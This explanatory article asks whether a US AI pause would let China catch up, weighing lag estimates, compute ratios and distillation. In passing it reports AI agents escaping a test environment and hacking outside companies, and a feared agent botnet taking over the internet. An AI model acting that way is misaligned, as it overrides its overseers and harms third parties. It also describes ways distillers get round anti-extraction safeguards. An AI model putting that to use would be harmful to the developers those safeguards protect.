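# Could pausing AI development backfire by letting a lagging country catch up?

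## What is the worry about pausing while a rival catches up?

An AI pause is a halt to making the most capable AI systems more capable, usually to give safety research time to catch up. Campaigners, scientists and some politicians have called for one since 2023. A persistent objection in Washington is that a pause by one country would backfire because a rival that did not stop would use the time to catch up or move ahead, leaving the world less safe than if nobody had paused. In nearly every version of the objection, the United States pauses and China continues.

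In this dispute, the *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of extending them. Developers advance it with better methods and more *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. The *leader* is the country with the most capable systems, and the *follower* is the country next behind it.

A *pause* stops the growth of AI capabilities, while *pacing* only slows it. Many people who now call for restraint insist on this difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses pacing to mean that companies should take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm that the companies have done so. He writes that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical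 progress.

A *unilateral pause* is a pause by one country alone, while a *mutual pause* is one in which the leader and its main rival stop together. People on both sides of the debate often don't say which kind they mean, and this causes much of the disagreement.

### Copying and overtaking

Talk of a rival "catching up" tends to merge a point about costs with a point about security.

A country that comes second has a second-mover advantage: it spends less because it knows which methods worked and need not pay for the failures. It can also train its own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting output from American models on a large scale. According to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the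 AI race*, the agencies put the total at billions of tokens (the units of data that a model processes) across millions of requests since at least late 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, told a House committee that to distil is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The accusation comes from one side of the rivalry, and the token count does not show how much of China's progress came from copying.

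The lagging-country problem is a security concern. The fear is that a state that is hostile to the leader, or less careful with the technology, will catch up or take the lead. This would be a problem even if that state developed everything itself. A friendly follower would pose a commercial problem at most, even if it copied everything.

Copying can help a follower catch up with a leader that has paused, but not overtake it, because nobody can copy a system that does not yet exist. A follower that relied mainly on copying the leader would close the gap during a pause and then slow down near where the leader stopped, while one with its own researchers and enough compute could go further. So when officials cite distillation as proof that China is close behind, they also give a reason to doubt that China would race ahead alone.

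### The argument in five premises

The full argument against a unilateral pause rests on five premises:

1. The leader has a lead to lose.
2. The follower keeps going when the leader slows.
3. The gap closes before the pause has paid for itself, that is, before safety research has removed more danger than the shrinking lead has added.
4. A closer or reversed race is more dangerous than a race with a clear leader.
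5. No agreement between the two countries can prevent this.

Few people in the debate deny that the United States is ahead, but they disagree about how far. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a second-hand and unfriendly account of his later writing. Others think the lead is larger, or is shrinking as Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. People who say China would keep going during an American pause usually assert it without giving evidence. Bessent, for example, said "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

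The premise about timing matters most, because it means the argument limits how long a pause can last rather than forbidding one. If the follower needs some time to catch up, the leader can stop for part of that time and still be ahead when it starts again. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits how far companies in democratic countries can slow down, and that Chinese projects could move ahead if those companies exceeded that limit. The limit is also why some people would save a pause for the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous.

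By Amodei's own numbers, this cap is tight. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. A lead of six to twelve months may not be long enough for that. He would make up the difference through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, which he thinks could widen the lead over three to five years.

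The claim that a closer race is more dangerous can also rest on either of two fears. One is that two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities will both cut corners on safety, and the other is that the wrong country will win. A short pause that reduced a long lead might create the first danger without the second. A reader who thinks all governments are equally likely to misuse advanced AI would worry only about the first.

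Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the difficulty with agreements to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each gains by refusing, whatever the other does. Two countries might both be safer if they both slowed down, but each risks defeat if it slows alone and gains by pressing on if its rival slows. The comparison assumes that a country does gain by pressing on. If the main danger is that AI systems escape the control of whoever builds them, a country that races ahead also endangers itself, so it has less reason to break an agreement.

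### The debate from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter on AI development. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The catch-up objection reached the Senate within a month. At an Armed Services subcommittee hearing covered by Fox News, Senator Mike Rounds asked whether competitors around the world would consider pausing too. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, answered that a verifiable international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible" and said he did not see how the United States would benefit. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, warned that Chinese models, which must display "socialist characteristics",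 might become the world's standard, and advised against "ceding our nascent advantage". Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the technology company Shift5, expected adversaries to continue.

Between them, the three men asserted that China would keep developing AI, that Chinese leadership in AI would do harm, and that no agreement could be verified. These were predictions, and the harm they described was a loss of influence over norms and standards more than a catastrophe. Later speakers have used the same structure of argument but warned of greater harm.

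Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal because he thought the extra time would have been useless, a concern unrelated to China. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought models showed enough successes and failures to make the extra time useful.

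Events in the summer of 2026 brought much of the industry to a similar view. Axios reported that in June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

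The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They gave the catch-up worry as part of the reason, saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blogger Zvi reproduces the text and a first-day tally of signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The signatories were a small minority of staff but unusually senior, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

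In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went from supporting preparations for a slowdown to supporting a slowdown itself. One reason was that AI was by then helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him worry that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

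He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

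In Kumari's summary, he ranks possible deals from a ban on certain dangerous uses, to shared testing and a global standards body, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He expects least from the speed limit. A broad agreement to hold back AI development would be much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. Any deal would need strong verification or terms modest enough that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage.

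Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call for a slowdown, but President Trump did not. He told reporters on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (MPR News, 2026) reports that he wants to keep the American lead over China. The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He was less absolute on NBC, where he accepted the need for some guardrails provided that the country kept its edge (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

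Bessent replied some weeks later in an interview, which El Balad reported in Arabic in *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*. He called the warnings exaggerated and said the United States could not let the Chinese overtake it. He also told executives who wanted regulation that they should slow down themselves. Johnson had likewise said it would be "fine" if the companies wanted to slow down, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had told them to go ahead.

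This permission is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. A voluntary slowdown by the leading American laboratories would give China as much time as the same slowdown ordered by Congress. These officials reject compulsion, but the China argument supports their position only if voluntary restraint would be much smaller than anything Congress might impose, and none of them defended that assumption.

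The response in China was no warmer at first. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance. The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and Bessent described a planned channel through which each side would warn the other of serious incidents. According to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), he also conceded that greater cooperation with China was desirable. An alert channel is much less than a mutual pause, but the plan for one counts against the claim that no agreement of any kind is possible.

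By the time Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if its safety and security work falls short. Anthropic intends to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to run it. Small-scale internal research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

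Amodei wants the law to go further. He asks for a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and power for the authorities to block models that fall short of safety standards.

All of this is pacing, and Amodei explicitly said he would not go further. Common Dreams quotes him calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also cited the technology's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

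Critics attacked the delay for different reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when the run was due to start and when it will start. The company had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month. A researcher at the safety organisation CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, thought the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop a dramatic acceleration. The episode provides little evidence about China, because six weeks is a small part of a lead of six to twelve months. The delay matters more in Anthropic's competition with other American companies, since Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

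### Who is asking for a unilateral pause?

Amodei rejects a pause without making clear which kind he means. Zvi reads the passage about authoritarian states as an objection to America, or Anthropic, stopping while China does not. He asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, and suspects he would not. If Zvi is right, China is not the deciding reason for Amodei's position, and an agreement with Beijing would not change his mind.

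Many of the best-known advocates of a pause want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a deal with China and an opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. The supporter quotes real campaigners. The activist group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pause advocate, writes in his book that the goal is not for one country to stop research and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then other countries follow. The claim that China would race ahead during an American pause applies only to a unilateral pause, so opponents of a mutual one have to show that China would refuse a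 deal or cheat on it.

The supporter in the dialogue also goes too far in claiming that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

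The sponsors want other countries to follow, and would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence anywhere. But their summary does not make the domestic pause conditional on China joining, so it would be unilateral in its first phase. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

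PauseAI calls for a treaty and states on its website that individual countries can and should act now. The director of PauseAI US, which runs its own campaign, thinks a pause by everyone would be ideal, but has argued in a personal capacity that a unilateral pause would be safer than none. On this view, an American pause would slow the whole field, because rivals would lose the frontier research they now imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights on their own.

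## Would China keep advancing if US laboratories slowed down?

Whether a US slowdown would also slow China depends on how much of China's progress begins in American laboratories. Nobody can observe that share directly, but researchers can measure how far behind Chinese models are, and several have tried to infer the causes of the gap from its size.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most published figures give the *calendar lag*, meaning how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every frontier model on this index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

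Estimates of the gap made during 2026 mostly fall between four and seven months. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, found that leading Chinese *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months. It used data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its own chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

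Chinese developers tend to rate their models more highly than outside evaluators do. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. A joint assessment by the US and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

Other comparisons use scores instead of months. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found an average gap of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. A 6 per cent gap can sound close to a tie even to readers who would consider half a year a solid lead in a field that moves this fast.

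A Chinese model can be a few per cent behind an American one in score and also months behind in time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's index when it came out in September 2025, 3 per cent below the 150.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released the month before. But an older OpenAI model, o3, had scored 146.8 in April, which put Qwen3-Max at least five months behind. The percentage also means less than it appears to, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch set the scale by giving two models scores of 130 and 150.

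Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate either. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI equates to four months, while Qwen3-Max trailed by about five points, which amounted to five months. Companies launch models at irregular intervals, and a single launch can sharply change the gap in points or in months.

The latest scores look worse for China. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At the start of September, the best open model trailed the leader by only three points. The gap grew because American companies released stronger models and Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models do poorly,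 such as how often a model makes things up, not because Chinese models got worse. The change looks much smaller when measured in months. Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the article's figure of nine months is a projection of what might happen as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

Release dates may also understate the American lead. In a December 2026 analysis, the newsletter ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The analyst personally estimates that this adds two months to the lead. For example, Epoch's data put Qwen3-Max five months behind OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. Counting from o3's announcement the previous December, the gap was nine months, although OpenAI may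 have changed the model before releasing it.

These figures don't predict how soon China would catch up if the United States stopped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. It is harder to estimate because it depends on assumptions about China's compute and talent, and about how much AI itself speeds up research.

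### What would the lag be without American help?

*Diffusion* is the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's work, through any channel. ChinaTalk calls it drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for planning a slowdown is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. In the second part they include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, and the help Chinese researchers get from using American models.

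A slowdown would end only those American contributions that depend on new US progress. If US companies stopped improving their models, Chinese laboratories would soon have nothing new to distil or steal. But smuggled chips would keep working, and so would the American coding assistants that Chinese engineers already use.

The most detailed attempt to put a number on this comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an edited podcast episode, give matching accounts of it:

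1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. This figure rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.
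4. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to the one that Epoch and others observe.

Sixteen times the compute is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, one doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation, at 6.5 months, is then worth two doublings, or four times the compute. This matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

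The result depends heavily on the compute ratio of 16. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of about five. With that ratio, the same formula gives a lead of about 7.5 months from compute alone. That is roughly the lag Epoch observes, so distillation would account for almost none of it.

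The higher ratio is probably the better one here, because national totals include chips that have nothing to do with frontier models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects a fivefold American advantage to produce a lead of only three to six months, similarly notes that both countries split their chips among many companies and uses. Company budgets also suggest a wide gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those are two of China's smaller developers, though, and the gap with Alibaba or ByteDance would be smaller.

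Converting a compute gap into a lag in months is also open to question, because a country short of chips can still concentrate them on a few important models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point about export controls, which affect a single training run less easily than a whole industry. If Chinese companies concentrate their chips this way, their best models would lag by less than 13 months even without distillation.

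Chinese companies might also get more out of each chip, but ChinaTalk rejects this idea. It draws on an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch that laboratories with little compute have no particular reason to find better algorithms faster than those with plenty. American laboratories can run more experiments. Chinese companies have made important discoveries about efficiency, but these spread to American companies too.

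The figure for distillation has the weakest support. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The experiment shows that distillation can work very well, but it can't establish how many months a Chinese company gains at the frontier by copying a foreign model that hides its reasoning. DeepSeek owned the model it copied and could see all of that model's output. A small model also has more to learn from a much stronger one than a nearly equal model does.

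ChinaTalk suspects that diffusion as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months to China, because distillation is only one channel. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that unreleased models add two months to the American lead. If compute alone implies a lead of 13 months and the true lead is nine, diffusion shortens it by about four. The effect could be larger only if the United States had advantages besides compute that would push its lead without diffusion past 13 months. ChinaTalk's headline comparison, which puts China six or seven months behind with American help and 13 or 14 without it, leaves out the two extra months.

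Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the institute's result. The highest guess is in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Even a gap of one or two years is longer than nearly every current measurement.

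The institute estimates that distillation recovers half of the ground China would otherwise lose through its shortage of chips, not that it produces half of China's progress. Whether a country stayed 6.5 or 13 months behind the leader year after year, it would be advancing just as fast as the leader. Without distillation China would be further behind, but the estimate gives no reason to think it would stop advancing.

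### How much do Chinese companies gain by copying?

Distillation is routine in the industry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) explains that developers can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model. Companies also distil their own models into smaller versions. American companies object to *adversarial distillation*, in which a rival collects a model's outputs without permission, often through covert accounts.

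Copying leading AI models has become more attractive as they have become more expensive to develop. American companies now use over half their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of compute because a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without running the failed attempts.

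The campaigns that American companies disclosed in 2026 grew quickly. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself over many steps. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time.

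In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Xiaomi gathered its customers' coding sessions.

These totals come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. It also uses the practice to make a political case, arguing that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the chip rules and large-scale extraction. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and also found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Much of it served to build small, cheap models for particular uses, which has little to do with the frontier. *China taps US AI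 models to train home-grown rivals*, the Straits Times article that carried the review, adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the abilities of a model trained on another model's outputs depend partly on how many outputs the copying company obtains and partly on how much compute it has for training. A company short of chips couldn't make full use of unlimited outputs.

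Some people who train models think others exaggerate the benefit of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation itself, explains that copied data mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The large gains come afterwards, when the laboratory trains the model on problems whose answers a computer can check.

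Lambert denies in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He thinks it would cost too much and not help much. Anthropic has described DeepSeek and others using Claude in a similar way, but Lambert replies that this doesn't show a substantial effect. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his earlier Interconnects analysis of the February campaigns, accepts that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster in a particular area. It calls the impact of those campaigns very mixed.

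Both sides could be partly right, because a model that starts with copied examples may need less reinforcement learning to reach a given level, even if its largest gains come from the laboratory's own training. They disagree about how much compute the head start saves. The Institute for Progress estimates that the head start is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. Neither the blog post nor Lambert offers a competing figure in months.

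The benefit probably also differs between companies. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from other parts of the business. Interconnected made this argument before Anthropic named Alibaba, one of the largest of those groups, as by far the biggest extractor. Alibaba's campaign shows that a company with plenty of data may still copy, though it might suffer less than an independent laboratory if it had to stop.

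### Can American companies block it?

To make copying harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automated classifiers to flag attempts at extraction, and check any reasoning that customers send back to them. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. According to Hindustan Times, these measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

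Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI reports that its *red-teamers*, people it asks to attack its own systems, now succeed in recovering hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Both companies measured their own results, and Anthropic can't count extraction that it fails to detect. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

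ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through servers abroad. Some resellers also sell their customers' prompts and the model's replies as training data. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

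Coding agents are especially hard to protect from copying. Hiding a model's reasoning is a strong defence when the reasoning is all that a copier wants, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. But an agent that writes software has to take visible actions, such as opening files, editing them and running tests, mostly on the customer's own machine. Without seeing the hidden reasoning, a Chinese laboratory can record those actions, run the tests to see which attempts worked, and use the successful ones to start its own reinforcement learning.

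According to ChinaTalk, China has copied most in coding and is closest to the United States there. Coding may also matter most for safety. AI research is largely software work, so a model that can program without supervision can help build its successor. It can also write programs that break into other people's systems. If the blocks on copying work for mathematics but fail for coding, they will protect the American lead least in the areas where it is most important.

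The new defences against distillation could eventually test the Institute for Progress's estimate that it shortens China's lag by 6.5 months. If the estimate is right and the defences stop most distillation, the lag should grow towards 13 months as new Chinese models come out. If the lag barely changes, either the defences have failed or distillation mattered less than the institute thought. But Washington has also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore be due to less distillation or less access to chips.

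### Other ways that progress spreads

Researchers spread ideas through publications, company blogs, job changes and conversations at parties. Much of this would continue during a slowdown, since American researchers could still publish and discuss what they already knew. How much would depend on what they were allowed to study. They could still publish new methods under a halt to larger training runs, but not under a ban on the kinds of research that produce those methods.

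Ideas also move from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. So some of the progress the two countries share began in China, although in ChinaTalk's view American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

Waiting also makes training materials cheaper. Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and for *training environments*, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks in which a model can practise. Suppliers often sell the same products to more customers months later, at far lower prices. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits a few months, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else. If American laboratories slowed down and bought fewer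 new environments, Chinese companies would have less to buy cheaply later, although suppliers could start selling new products to them directly.

Theft differs from the other channels because it can transfer a complete capability at once. A thief who obtains a model's weights doesn't have to train a student model or reproduce the research. A slowdown would not reduce the risk of existing models being stolen. It might even make a stolen model more valuable, since the model would stay near the frontier for longer, so security matters more during a slowdown than before it.

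### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two policies that it considers politically possible and potentially effective. The first would restrict what companies put into AI development, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. The second would let companies keep building but make them delay the release of new models for safety testing. ChinaTalk expects the restrictions to shrink the American lead without eliminating it, and the release delays to preserve the lead or perhaps widen it. It concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

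A limit on US compute would shrink the US lead less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. The table estimates the effect by extending the Institute for Progress's relation between compute and time. It assumes that Chinese compute stays the same and that the lead has had time to adjust.

| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months |
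|---|---|---|
| 16 times (current estimate) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (US gives up half) | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times (US gives up three-quarters) | 6.5 months | None |

Halving American compute shortens the lead by a quarter if nobody copies, but by half if distillation continues as before. The last row of the table is too pessimistic, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy, so distillation would gain it less than 6.5 months. Even so, American companies could cut their compute much further and still stay ahead if they could prevent copying. The table also depends on the starting ratio of 16. With a starting ratio of five, halving American compute would leave a lead of about 4.3 months before any distillation.

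The effect of restricting automated research is harder to estimate. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress found conflicting evidence on whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that progress had sped up with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. If automation has added little so far, American companies would lose little by limiting it now. But if it becomes the main source of progress, a Chinese laboratory that kept using it could advance much faster than estimates based on its computing power would suggest.

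The case for delaying releases is that Chinese laboratories learn from American models. Suppose this learning puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American laboratories start holding back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true balance between the countries may hardly change. The better China is at copying, the more a delay would hold it back.

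This works only if the models stay secret. A company that gave selected customers early access would give others a chance to copy its model, and one with poor security might have the weights stolen before release. The effect would also be delayed, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models already on sale.

A delay would also make the American lead look smaller. Epoch and others date models by their public release, so a six-month delay could cut a measured lag of seven months to about one, at least until Chinese progress slowed. The true gap might be unchanged, but politicians watching the published figures would see China catching up and might abandon the policy just as it began to work.

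Release delays also do little about dangers inside the laboratories. ChinaTalk does not count these delays as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing at the same speed. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. Release delays therefore preserve the most of the American lead but add the least time for alignment research. ChinaTalk suggests combining them with pacing, which would add some time for that research but give up part of the lead.

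ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue under these policies, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Neither policy is a full pause, though. A fixed cut in compute might shrink the US lead to a lower level and leave it there, while a full pause would let China keep gaining for as long as the pause lasted.

### What China could do alone

Chinese laboratories would continue their own research whichever policy the United States chose. They already lead the world in technical work on making models more efficient, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. China also has many of the world's best AI researchers, and it would keep its existing chips during an American pause.

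China may depend less on US models than its current copying suggests. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training data as good as what Western suppliers sell. The author suspects that Chinese laboratories copy models because it is much cheaper and easier than organising those experts. If so, the end of distillation would raise their costs and slow them for a while, but they could build up a domestic supply of training data. An estimate based on what they copy today can't show how well they would adapt after a year with nothing new to copy.

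Chips and money would be harder to replace. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they give their best models away. Reinforcement learning and human experts cost more than copying, so these companies would have to fund more of their own progress with much less revenue than their American rivals. The Chinese government could make up the difference, and an American pause might give it a reason to do so.

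American companies also influence the direction of Chinese research. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022. It had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. ChatGPT convinced its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that large language models were worth a serious bet. Estimates based on compute or distillation leave out this kind of help, which China would find the hardest to replace if nobody else were exploring ahead of it. But the direction of the next few steps is already clear, because American companies have publicly described their plans to automate AI research.

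Some Chinese executives worry about this dependence. Liang warned in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason. It paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

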